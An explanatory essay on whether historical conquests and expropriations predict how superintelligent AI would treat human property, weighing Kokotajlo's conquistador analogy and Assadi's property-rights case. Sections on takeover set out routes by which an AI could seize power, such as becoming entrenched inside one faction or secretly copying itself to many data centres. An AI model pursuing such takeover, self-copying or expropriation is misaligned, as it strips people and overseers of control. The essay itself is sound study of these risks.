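# Can the human history of power and property predict what advanced AI will do?

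## What is being predicted, and how a past case can bear on it

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers who write about the long-term future often use human history to predict how very capable AI systems would treat people. They cite conquests, revolutions, declining aristocracies and slave revolts, and they reach opposite conclusions. Much of the dispute is about whether AIs that did all the useful work would still honour humans' ownership of land and company shares.

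Restrepo (2025) has built an economic model of the first half of that supposition, in which computers can perform every valuable task. As computing capacity grows, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce the same human work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Humans may keep some inessential jobs in this model, so "all the useful work" is a slight overstatement.

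*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that income will go to the owners of capital once machines can replace workers. Today capital needs workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. Once machines can do the work, this no longer happens, and the owners' share of income, historically between 20 and 40 percent in developed countries, climbs towards 100 percent. People with assets become rentiers, who live on income from what they own rather than from work, while people without assets are in trouble. As of 2022, some 42 percent of Americans held no stocks.

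Trammell and Patel assume that ownership still pays, and ask how unequal the result would be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *Dos Capital*, asks why private property should survive at that scale. A rentier with no labour to sell would depend entirely on its survival.

### Power, motives and what is left over

Writers often treat three predictions as one, though each needs its own evidence: that AIs could take power from humans, that they would want to, and that they would leave humans little or nothing.

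Whether AIs could take power depends on their abilities and on how quickly they gain them. The worry is about superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a society of them, far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. People usually call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". In a fast takeoff, which lasts days to months, a single system might pull ahead of everyone else before they could respond. A slow takeoff lasts years to decades, which leaves time for many AIs of differing abilities to work alongside people and under their laws.

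Whether AIs would want power depends on their goals. An AI is misaligned, though not necessarily hostile, if its goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would all find resources, survival and power useful. The economist Henry Thompson, in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives the example of a factory-cleaning AI that does its job better if it can amass supplies.

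Writers on AI risk already keep these two apart. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, distinguishes the control problem (whether humans could contain or deactivate such a system) from the alignment problem (whether its goals would stay consistent with human values). In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats the claim that an AI would seek power separately from the claim that it would succeed in disempowering humanity. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), assigned a probability to each premise of the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that critics can dispute an argument of this kind at many points. The last step, from the disempowerment of humanity to catastrophe, is also a premise that can be disputed.

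That last step involves property. A property right is a claim, respected by others or enforced by an authority, to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. Expropriation means taking property from its holder without agreed payment, and it is total when the holder is left with nothing. Thompson objects that economists writing about AI risk mostly assume that a misaligned AI will harm humans, and he uses a simple game to show why they should not.

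In the game, an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, humans own the zinc, and the AI gives human welfare no weight. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can either let the theft go or recover the zinc and punish the AI. The AI gains S from unpunished theft and E from trade, and it loses P if the humans punish it. Thompson assumes S > E > −P, so the AI's choice depends on what it expects the humans to do. The humans lose H if they let the theft go and C if they punish it. The threat of punishment is credible if C is smaller than H, so the AI trades. If C is larger, the AI steals, even though its goals are the same.

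Thompson then takes away the humans' power to punish. He argues that they fare worse with each protection they lose, but face the worst outcome only if they also have nowhere to flee and the AI cares only about the short run. This result depends heavily on the assumption that humans own or make something the AI wants. An AI that could produce everything itself, more cheaply than the people occupying the land, would have less reason for restraint. Still, the game shows that a misaligned AI would not necessarily take everything.

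Good alignment may not protect existing property either. In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen ridicules the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. He argues, in part, that even a well-aligned AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. It might cancel the shares and treat everyone generously. One reader comments that if AI is misaligned then obviously nobody gets anything. Another objects, rightly it seems, that this depends on how it is misaligned.

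"Honouring the titles" also covers a wide range of outcomes. AIs might tax human wealth heavily, or seize the land and pay its former owners an allowance. They might respect every contract and still end up with everything, because, as Lermen notes, a much cleverer party could surely get people to sign their property away. So a prediction that AIs will keep to the law rules out less than it seems to, and a prediction that they will expropriate humans needs to specify how much they would take.

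### Patterns and mechanisms

Some writers argue from history by extending a pattern. Lermen, for example, cites the Aztecs' gold, which the Spanish could simply take, and Venezuela's oil, which the country lacks the military strength to protect. He concludes that people who own a great deal will probably lose it to someone with much more power. Arguments of this type place the new case in a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in the new one. If the stronger party usually took the weaker party's goods, a superintelligence probably will too.

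Counting past cases lets us make a prediction without knowing why the stronger party took things, but stronger parties do not always take what they could. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), observes that Alaska holds roughly $1 trillion of wealth outside federal hands, which the other forty-nine states could take from Alaskans by constitutional amendment or by war, but do not. Amazon does not rob the man selling ice cream on the beach either. These exceptions disappear if we narrow the reference class to encounters between strangers with no common law, but we cannot tell from the tally alone whether AIs and humans belong in the narrow class or the broad one.

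The alternative is to take a mechanism from the past case, meaning the chain of causes that produced the outcome, and check whether its scope conditions hold in the new case. A scope condition is something that must be true for the mechanism to work, such as the two sides being roughly equal in strength or one needing the other's labour. Thompson starts with a pattern of Viking raids, feudal tribute and grasping governments, but within a few pages he turns to mechanisms and asks what gave the strong a reason to hold back when they did.

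Pensioners, for example, mostly cannot fight for their savings and no longer sell their labour, yet in a well-run country they keep what they own. One plausible explanation is that younger people rely on the same banks and courts, and expect to grow old themselves. The first condition might hold for AIs if they settled disputes with one another under the same law that protected humans. The second would not, since no AI will grow old and become a human, but an AI that newer models are about to make obsolete could have a similar motive, because it may want protection for its own savings. Whether that would be enough is debatable, but identifying the mechanism gives the debate a specific question.

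A prediction that depends on many such conditions can be unlikely to hold even if each condition is probably met. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit imagines an analysis that ignores ten considerations, any of which could reverse its result. If the usual view has a 60 percent chance of being right on each, the analysis has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of holding, or about 0.6 percent. This assumes that the ten are independent and that one error is enough to overturn the result, which will often be too harsh. The calculation still illustrates the risk of applying a mechanism to a world of AIs after checking only the conditions that come to mind.

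In bare form, an argument of this kind goes as follows:

- A had C.
- B is like A in the respects that produced C.
- So B will have C.

The inference from A to B is weak unless the features they share are the ones that produced C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out a looser version, in which B need only resemble A in certain known respects, and illustrates it with an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid argued that other planets may have living creatures because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But he had no grounds for thinking that moons or rotation produced life on Earth, and a longer list of such likenesses would not have strengthened his argument. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known likenesses and the feature being inferred. She also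 required that the two cases not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection, which amounts to a check on scope conditions.

Differences between two cases can also be irrelevant to a comparison. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. So AIs' being made of silicon or having no childhood does not by itself count against a historical comparison. A critic has to show that the difference interrupts the mechanism the comparison relies on.

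In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over when a similarity between two things supports a prediction. Yudkowsky argued in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* that two things with one property in common need not share any other. Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that which similarities matter depends on what one wants to know. If a hammer and a mask have similar texture and colour, the similarity matters for decorating a wall but doesn't help in working out how hard either would be to carry around. Hanson agreed that the creation of machine minds must differ in detail from everything before it, but denied that this makes the past uninformative.

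Hanson's point about purpose applies directly to the three predictions, because the same conquest may be good evidence on one question and nearly worthless on another. Someone asking whether a small force can overthrow a much larger society should compare weapons, organisation and allies, while someone asking what the winners will leave the losers should consider, among other things, whether the winners need the losers' labour.

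Even a sound analogy gives limited support. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book on the subject, Kenny Easwaran notes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. How much this weakness matters depends on how much one claims. Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "not unplausible" because its conclusion was so modest, whereas John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because so much about the planets was unknown. A historical case may likewise show that an outcome deserves to be taken seriously without showing that it is likely, and writers on AI do not always make clear which they mean to show.

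### Three readings of the record

Hanson and Assadi read history as support for coexistence under law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares the arrival of vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and cares mainly that the inhabitants respect property, and much less that they share the retiree's values. Assadi proposes a mechanism in which secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so. AIs that robbed humans would give one another reason to fear being robbed next, and in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that they would wreck a system that is very valuable to them.

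Assadi says his reading of history depends on there being many AIs that have developed within human institutions, cannot coordinate perfectly, and cannot win alone. A fast takeoff would remove most of these conditions. The concern is that AI could cause one by improving its own software in a feedback loop. In the model Assadi uses, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the process explodes if r is above 1. Based on past AI progress, he thinks the odds that r is above 1 are about even. But chips would be in fixed supply during such an explosion, and AIs would have to generate all their own data, so he puts the chance of one at only 5 to 10 percent. If the chance is much higher, his reading of history is a weaker guide to what AI will do.

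Other writers take history as a warning of dispossession. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses the conquistadors to argue that a small group can seize power over far larger societies, but he cautions that such cases prove nothing about AI. Kulveit is concerned more with legal ownership than with conquest. He points out that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, and that its enforcement ultimately rests on the state's monopoly on violence. Under colonial and despotic regimes, such records gave owners little protection once those in power stopped caring about the records.

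Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think human precedent hardly applies. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, they doubt that there would be a society of rival AIs, since one might dominate the rest or several might merge. If there were such a society, its members could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws assign most of the property to mice. They do not claim to know when or how the humans there would take over, only that the arrangement could not last. They choose mostly animal comparisons because, in their view, humans would lack both the leverage and the skill at making verifiable deals needed to join the AIs' bargain, whatever weaker human groups secured from stronger ones in the past.

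## The conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In the early sixteenth century, the Spaniards Cortés and Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Albuquerque defeated states that had far more people and soldiers than they did. Kokotajlo treats their campaigns as precedents for an AI takeover. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on why the invaders won.

### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million inhabitants, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission. He scuttled his ships so that his men could not turn back, and marched inland, fighting some peoples and allying with others who resented Aztec rule.

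The emperor Moctezuma admitted the Spaniards to the capital, Tenochtitlán, where they eventually took him hostage. In 1520 a larger Spanish force landed with orders to arrest Cortés. He left some of his men in the city, defeated the newcomers on the coast and enlisted the survivors, but the city's people rose against him when he returned. The historian Camilla Townsend recounts in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that between 400 and 600 Spaniards died as they fled along the causeways, as did at least a thousand warriors from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs that had sided with Cortés.

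Cortés regrouped in Tlaxcala and attacked again. By May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon and 13 boats. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés also had 80,000 to 200,000 native allies and faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. By those estimates, Spaniards made up about one in 80 to one in 200 of the soldiers on the winning side.

Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had swept the country, and a civil war was just ending. The winner, Atahualpa, let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised that he came in peace. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, seized him and gave orders through him for months. They then killed him and took Cuzco with the help of some Inca generals. After that the Spaniards ruled through puppet emperors. The most important, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements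 but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, Afonso de Albuquerque set out to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He helped the king of Portugal plan this in 1506 and had carried out the plan by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and received more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, but like them he depended on local allies. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did, though Portuguese ships and armour were somewhat better.

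### Kokotajlo's inference

Kokotajlo is arguing against the idea that an AI would need godlike technology, or an ability to persuade anyone of anything, before it could defeat humanity. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Small forces have occasionally conquered large regions within a few years.
2. They did so with a minuscule share of the world's resources, a modest lead in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place they were invading, and feuds in their own ranks.
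3. So those handicaps do not rule out conquest.
4. An AI might have a similar lead over its opponents, and similar handicaps.
5. So a takeover by such an AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people tend to think.

Many historical details support the second step. Spaniards had known of the Americas for less than three decades when Cortés set out. Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow conquistadors during his conquest. Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival, and other rivals at home eventually had him demoted. Kokotajlo says that Cortés landed with about a thousandth of the troops Tenochtitlán had. Kokotajlo's own figures for the siege suggest a ratio between one in 600 and one in 160, which is still an enormous disparity.

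Kokotajlo thinks equipment alone cannot explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country much better. His guess, which he calls non-expert, is that the invaders also needed the strategic and diplomatic cunning they had gained from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. An AI might get the same advantage from greater intelligence. Its technological lead might consist entirely of software for piloting drones, breaking into computer systems, analysing military intelligence and producing propaganda.

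Up to the third step, the argument is a counterexample. One clear exception refutes the claim that only a force stronger than everyone else combined can conquer a large society, however rare such exceptions are. But it doesn't show how often small forces succeed.

These conquests also bear only on whether AIs could take power. Cortés and Pizarro crossed an ocean to conquer, so their success is no evidence about whether an AI would want to.

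### Allies with a war of their own

Many historians would object to the first step. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Jason Dyck (2024) complains that scholars have spent much of five centuries asking how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires, a question he considers misleading. According to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native peoples saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, describes the fall of Tenochtitlán as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards to advance their own political goals.

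On this account, the coalition that took Tenochtitlán was probably about as large as the army defending it, so Cortés's resources were not minuscule by the time he won.

Kokotajlo can accept much of this, since he already attributes a large part of the conquerors' success to diplomacy. He suggests imagining an AI takeover as a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. A small party that can assemble a coalition and then dominate it would be about as dangerous as one that could win alone. But this leaves the question of why the Spaniards ended up in control, when they made up around one percent of their coalition and later broke their treaties with the rest of it.

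Townsend's answer is technology, in which she includes ships, horses, navigation and printing as well as weapons. She agrees that Cortés would have lost without native allies, but argues that technology kept them on his side. The Tlaxcalans fought him briefly before joining him. During that fighting he burned more than ten of their villages, while his long-range weapons kept them from burning his camp. Moctezuma offered a year's tax relief to towns that stayed loyal, but this was a weak incentive when Cortés's horsemen could arrive the next day.

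Ships may have mattered even more. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, after the flight from Tenochtitlán, and three more came early in 1521. During the final siege, many allies withdrew after the defenders captured and sacrificed some forty Spaniards. The usual explanation for their return is that Aztec priests had promised a victory within eight days that did not come. Townsend points out that, in Cortés's own account, the allies came back just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. The order of events in a letter is weak evidence of a cause, but resupply is a plausible one, because people choosing a side would want to know which could replace its losses.

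Townsend's account counts against Kokotajlo's claim that the technological lead was modest. She thinks Cortés, or some expedition soon after his, was bound to win. The Spaniards were nearly invincible in open country, and Cortés fought for the first several weeks of his second campaign without losing a man. Native archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, but metal armour stopped most of their arrows. The Aztecs adapted quickly, using longer spears against horses and zigzagging their canoes to avoid gunfire. But when they captured a cannon, they had neither the powder nor the skill to use it, and sank it in the lake.

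That cannon also shows a weakness in the thought experiment about 500 local warriors. They too would have run out of powder, with no ships to bring more, so their likely failure would not show that Cortés's cunning made the difference.

The evidence for superior cunning is weaker than it looks. According to the news outlet ICT, Restall considers it a myth that the Aztecs lost because the Spaniards duped them. Much of the story of Cortés's audacity comes from his own letters, in which he claims to have arrested Moctezuma within about a week of arriving and ruled through him for months. Townsend doubts this because Cortés had one translator, depended on the city for every meal, and needed the story as a legal pretext for treating later resistance as treason. She dates the arrest to April 1520, when the rival Spanish army arrived and he had little left to lose. She also disputes that Moctezuma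 let the Spaniards in through poor judgement. He knew they won battles in the open, and a costly fight outside his capital would have encouraged his subject peoples to revolt.

Kokotajlo says that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because they won with even less of an advantage overall. That follows only if their technological lead was small. If it was as large as Townsend thinks, the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro show what a large lead can do.

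### Smallpox

Kokotajlo's readers objected most strongly to his treatment of disease. Matthew Barnett and others argued that he had greatly understated its importance, and many historians also emphasize it. According to a SuperSummary study guide, the first of the five factors that Restall says together explain the outcome is epidemic disease, to which Europeans had some immunity and native peoples had none. In response to his readers, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limitation after reading three long histories of the period.

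His case is strongest for Mexico. In a discussion of the post, Kokotajlo points out that smallpox struck only after Cortés had found allies, come close to ruling the capital, and fled it. The disease killed his allies as well as the defenders, and the last battle was still a hard fight against a very large army. Townsend likewise notes that one can argue disease was not decisive, since it weakened both sides. Kokotajlo concedes that it may have helped the Spaniards later, when they turned on their allies.

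In Peru, smallpox had probably killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war was a fight over the succession. If so, disease caused the division that Pizarro exploited. If an epidemic killed nine in ten of several million people, hundreds of thousands would remain against 168 soldiers, so a Spanish victory might still seem surprising. But the survivors would have lost commanders, administrators and harvests, and might be unable to act together at all. The disagreement over Peru depends on how much power a society keeps after such losses, which is hard to determine.

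Kokotajlo also replies that neither plague nor civil war contributed to Albuquerque's success. This is true, and it answers the claim that small European forces won only where disease had arrived first. But Albuquerque took ports rather than empires. *Myths of military revolution*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution partly to local allies and especially to the deference Europeans showed to powerful non-Western states. The article also dismisses military innovation as insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with Townsend's account of Mexico but easier to reconcile with events in the Indian Ocean.

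Together, the three conquests do not quite provide the precedent Kokotajlo wants. Albuquerque, who had a modest technological advantage and no plague to help him, gained a chain of harbours. Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires, but they had steel and horses that their opponents lacked, and disease helped them for at least part of the time.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo responds to the objection that he picked three conquerors who happened to be lucky. He says luck or individual genius might explain one great conqueror, but is unlikely to explain three from the same small region within a few years. He also says he isn't ignoring many failed conquests, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and the Portuguese had only one Indian Ocean to try to control. He says he had never heard of Albuquerque before the morning he began writing, and found him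 by looking for a similar story from around that time, which the other two cases had led him to expect.

The prediction is some evidence, but someone searching for similar stories will find successes and miss failures. The cases were also not independent if, as Kokotajlo believes, Pizarro learned from Cortés. Many expeditions failed. The University of West Florida's *The Settlement of Spanish Florida* lists the expeditions to what is now the southeastern United States, and the larger Spanish ones went as follows.

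| Leader and date | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León, 1521 | 2 ships, 200 colonists | A Calusa attack drove them off and fatally wounded him |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, 1526 | 6 ships, 600 colonists | The colony collapsed in about a month; a quarter of the colonists got back to the Caribbean |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, 1528 | About 400 men | Four survivors reached Mexico City eight years later |
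| Hernando de Soto, 1539–1543 | 9 ships, about 600 people | No conquest or settlement; half survived |
| Tristán de Luna, 1559–1561 | 11 ships, 1,500 people | A hurricane wrecked the fleet and the hungry colony withdrew |
| Pedro Menéndez de Avilés, 1565 | 5 ships, about 800 people | Founded St. Augustine |

Most of these forces were larger than the one Cortés landed with, all were larger than Pizarro's, and they had the same kinds of weapons. Soto had served under Pizarro in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks made the difference, but he conquered nothing. *The Western Invasion*, an encyclopedia article on the early Florida expeditions, describes how he extorted food from the people he met and dressed his men in light Aztec armour, which let them roam the interior for years.

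Some ventures elsewhere also failed. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led a disastrous march over the snowbound Andes in 1534–35 to seize the north of the Inca empire, but other Spaniards had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but lost it by 1556. The World History Encyclopedia notes that monarchs preferred to let adventurers bear the cost of such expeditions because the chances of getting home alive were small.

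Florida may have held out when Mexico did not partly because of how the societies were organised. The historian Alistair Hennessy observes that the centralised, agricultural Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic hunters and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries. Whoever held Atahualpa could give orders through a hierarchy that people were used to obeying. Florida had no single ruler whose capture would have given an invader control of the region. Its peoples could also exploit an invader's greed. *The Western Invasion* recounts that the Timucua hid their food from Narváez and told him repeatedly that their enemies, the Apalachee, had plenty of gold. He then marched off to attack the Apalachee, who had no gold.

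Some of these failures were not military defeats. Storms ruined Luna's expedition, and Soto's men might have tried harder to stay if they had found wealth like Peru's. Still, the failures contradict Kokotajlo's claim that there were few of them, and they suggest that the kind of society under attack mattered at least as much as the invaders' skill. They don't refute the claim that small forces occasionally conquer large regions.

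### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The conquerors' use of local rivalries is the part of this history that applies most easily to AI. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs long before the Spanish arrived, and they saw a powerful newcomer as a way to win. Governments and companies today also have rivals, and any of them might give a capable AI more authority to gain an advantage. An AI could gain power this way without defeating humanity as a whole, by being useful to one faction and then becoming too entrenched for that faction to remove.

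It is less clear that an AI would have a distant base like the Spaniards'. Kokotajlo says that the conquests went ahead more or less without support from home, and Spain did commit only a tiny part of its strength. Restall, as Dyck summarises him, sees the conquistadors as free agents whom later writers portrayed as royal soldiers. But ships kept coming, and the Aztecs could not reach the ports that sent them. An AI runs on chips and electricity in places that humans control, at least at first. If people noticed what it was doing, they could cut off its supplies, which Moctezuma could not do to the Spaniards. An AI that had secretly copied itself to many data centres, or whose human partners were protecting its hardware, would be in a stronger position.

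An AI also starts out inside the society it would have to overcome, which has both disadvantages and advantages for it. Moctezuma had the coast watched and had painters record the numbers of Spanish men, horses and ships, but when he asked priests and sages from across his realm who the strangers were, they found nothing in their books. The people who build AI systems can test and alter them, and have read many warnings about takeover. But Cortés needed interpreters and had to learn Mexican politics as he went, while an AI trained on human writing would know our languages, laws and feuds from the start. It might also already be working inside ministries, banks and armies. If Hennessy's contrast applies to modern states, their centralised administration could be a weakness, because someone who controls the channels that carry orders has less need to defeat the people who carry them out.

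One of Kokotajlo's readers asked why, if small groups can carry out such takeovers, we do not see them today. The reader suggested, among other answers, that a leading power might punish the attempt and that there is not much economic value to gain. The risk of punishment might hold back an AI that was only slightly ahead, if outside powers noticed in time and were not relying on the same system. The economic answer seems less reassuring, since an AI able to run what it seized could gain a great deal.

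The outcome would also depend on the other AIs. Kokotajlo argues that one AI could take over during a slow takeoff even if it were only somewhat better than its rivals, and that AIs might conquer the world while competing fiercely among themselves, as the conquistadors did. He asks why no local ruler managed to divide the invaders instead, and answers that it was partly the invaders' cunning "but mostly other things", which leaves a gap in his argument. Townsend's account suggests that the Aztecs did try, rising when they saw Cortés at odds with the army sent to arrest him. They inflicted heavy losses on the Spaniards and drove them out of the city, but could not acquire horses, armour and gunpowder before they came back. In a slow takeoff, people would have AIs nearly as capable as the one they were fighting, if those AIs stayed loyal. In a fast takeoff, they might have nothing comparable,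 which would put them closer to the Aztecs' position.

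## What stronger societies took from weaker ones

Cortés's victory put Spain in control of Mexico without settling how much the people there would keep. Lermen cites the Aztecs' loss of their gold as a warning to anyone who hopes to stay rich alongside a superintelligence. But Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility after the same conquest.

Assadi argues that conquerors rarely took everything. He says they tended to take more when they were much more sophisticated than the people they conquered. When taking made sense for the conqueror, he adds, it often happened in military encounters between groups that shared no legal system. His extreme case is Tasmania, where he says the British also found no authority to negotiate with.

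Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, objected that conquerors did expropriate people fairly often. He had the impression that the Romans would enslave a population that refused to surrender, and he noted that many countries have taken part of what another country owned, presumably sometimes because it was profitable. Assadi replied that the Romans did not enslave everyone in Gaul or take most of its land, and that their treatment of Carthage was unusual. But he agreed that taking part of a people's property can be economically rational.

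Both of them could be right, because "not total" covers everything from a light tax to the loss of all but a garden plot. The term can also obscure enslavement. If a conqueror leaves nine villages on their fields and sells the people of a tenth into slavery, the expropriation is partial for the region, even though the people of the tenth village have lost all they owned and become property themselves.

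Suppose that human wealth would have grown a thousandfold in an AI economy, and that AIs take 99 percent of it. Humans would still have ten times what they own today, which would be far better than extinction and might even be comfortable. But this calculation only works for wealth that grows with the economy, unlike the land people live on or their share of political power.

### Native nobles and Indian princes

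The Spaniards in Mexico were far too few to farm the country or collect its tribute themselves. Assadi argues that the Aztec royals survived because keeping them made Mexico easier to run, since everyone already agreed on who the king was. Spanish officials kept appointing native rulers of Texcoco, one of the three leading cities of the Aztec alliance, until they abolished the office in 1564.

Tlaxcala did better than most. It had fought on the Spanish side, and Assadi says it kept some of its lands. The Spanish king gave it the title of city in 1535. In 1591 the viceroy sent Tlaxcalans to found six colonies in the north, where Spanish settlers wanted allies against hostile peoples. The Tlaxcalans were therefore still militarily useful seventy years after the conquest, which probably helped them keep their privileges.

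The Spaniards still seized treasure and sovereignty, and lived largely on native tribute and labour. A conqueror who rules through the old nobility can let the nobles keep their titles while working their subjects very hard.

In India, according to Assadi, some royal houses that predated British rule kept their lands and titles until it ended. The rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, to newly independent India. The British probably had much the same reason for restraint as the Spanish, because a prince who kept order and collected his own taxes saved them the expense of doing it. Fear of revolt mattered too. The British annexed several princely states in the years before the great rebellion of 1857 and largely stopped afterwards.

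The Indian princes are an awkward precedent for people who live off property, since the princes helped the empire govern. After the British left, Hyderabad's ruler faced a government that had its own officials and wanted a single country, and he lost his state within about a year.

### Pasture or taxes in north China

The Mongols considered taking nearly everything from the people of north China. When Ögödei became Great Khan in 1229, his armies had been fighting the Jin dynasty there for almost twenty years. They had handed out large groups of people as slaves and taken over wide tracts of farmland for grazing. In his 1960 dissertation, the historian Igor de Rachewiltz describes a court faction, led by a man named Begder, that wanted to annihilate the native population and turn all the occupied land into pasture.

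Yelü Chucai, an adviser whose family had served the Jin, argued against this with revenue figures. *Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi* (Sletneva, 2022) lists the annual revenue he promised: 500,000 liang of silver (nearly 19 tonnes), 80,000 pieces of silk and over 400,000 shi of grain (more than 28,000 tonnes). Ögödei let him try. Yelü Chucai divided the north into ten tax districts and staffed their offices with former Jin officials. The first full returns, in September 1231, matched his forecast, and Ögödei immediately made him head of the secretariat.

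Yelü Chucai seems to have understood which arguments would work. Rachewiltz says he had no illusions about the Mongols and appealed to their greed. Some years later, when Mongol officials wanted to tax each adult man instead of each household, he told them that people would pay for one year and then run away.

This account may simplify what happened. Much of it comes from an inscription that Yelü Chucai's son commissioned and a friend of Yelü Chucai wrote. Rachewiltz suspects that Yelü Chucai's biographer exaggerated his role in some other episodes, and knows of no Persian or Arabic source that mentions him. Still, the tax offices did bring in revenue, and the Mongols went on taxing north China, however much or little his powers of persuasion mattered.

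This case also strongly supports Filan's challenge. According to the same inscription, slaves belonging to Mongol princes, dignitaries and army leaders made up half the population of north China by 1234. That figure may be inflated, but Rachewiltz also reports that former Jin officials were listed in the census as slaves. In practice, the early reforms increased the tax burden on individuals, because armies in the field kept making their own demands on top of the new taxes. The yearly silver quota doubled after the Mongols conquered Henan in 1233–34. In Rachewiltz's judgement, the Mongols borrowed Chinese methods only to exploit the country more efficiently.

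The north Chinese escaped annihilation because they could produce silver, silk and grain every year, and because someone persuaded the khan that this was worth more than turning their land into pasture. Their usefulness protected farming and most of the farmers' lives, but it did much less to protect their freedom.

### The Cherokee

Assadi treats the removal of the Cherokee from Georgia as a mistake by the conqueror, and contrasts the policies of two American presidents. Thomas Jefferson thought that Native peoples needed so much land only because they hunted or used simple farming. Assadi roughly estimates that with modern agriculture they might need a tenth of it. Jefferson's government would offer ploughs and training, take most of the land, and recognise Native borders around the rest. Assadi calls this a semi-coerced sale.

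The Cherokee took up modern farming and adopted a system of government similar to the American one, as Jefferson wanted. They also had treaties with the federal government. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration then abandoned the treaties and sent the Cherokee, along with other tribes, to Oklahoma.

Assadi blames removal on racist ideology and a lack of police to keep the settlers out. He argues that it also left Americans worse off, because tribes further west learned that the United States did not keep its word, and the wars against them became costlier. That may be true of the country as a whole, but the settlers who pushed for removal got farms at once, while soldiers, taxpayers and later migrants presumably bore much of the burden.

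A group of AIs could have the same problem. Filan imagines that each of many AIs has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans, and worries that once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI expropriates humans is 39 percent with a hundred AIs and 92 percent with five hundred. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan replies that Jackson was president, so it would have been hard for the United States to police him.

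Even Jefferson's plan, the policy Assadi prefers, would have taken about nine-tenths of the Cherokee's land, by Assadi's own figure. He thinks the plan was economically rational, though he does not say it was just. If AIs offered humanity the same terms, most people would call it a catastrophe, even though the expropriation would not be total.

### Tasmania

Assadi regards the conquest of Tasmania as the closest to what writers on AI risk fear. The British founded a penal settlement there in 1803, when the island had between 3,000 and 7,000 Aboriginal inhabitants. The violence was sporadic for about twenty years. But between 1815 and 1830 the number of colonists rose from about 2,000 to 24,000, and their flocks grew to 680,000 sheep, which grazed on land where Aboriginal people hunted.

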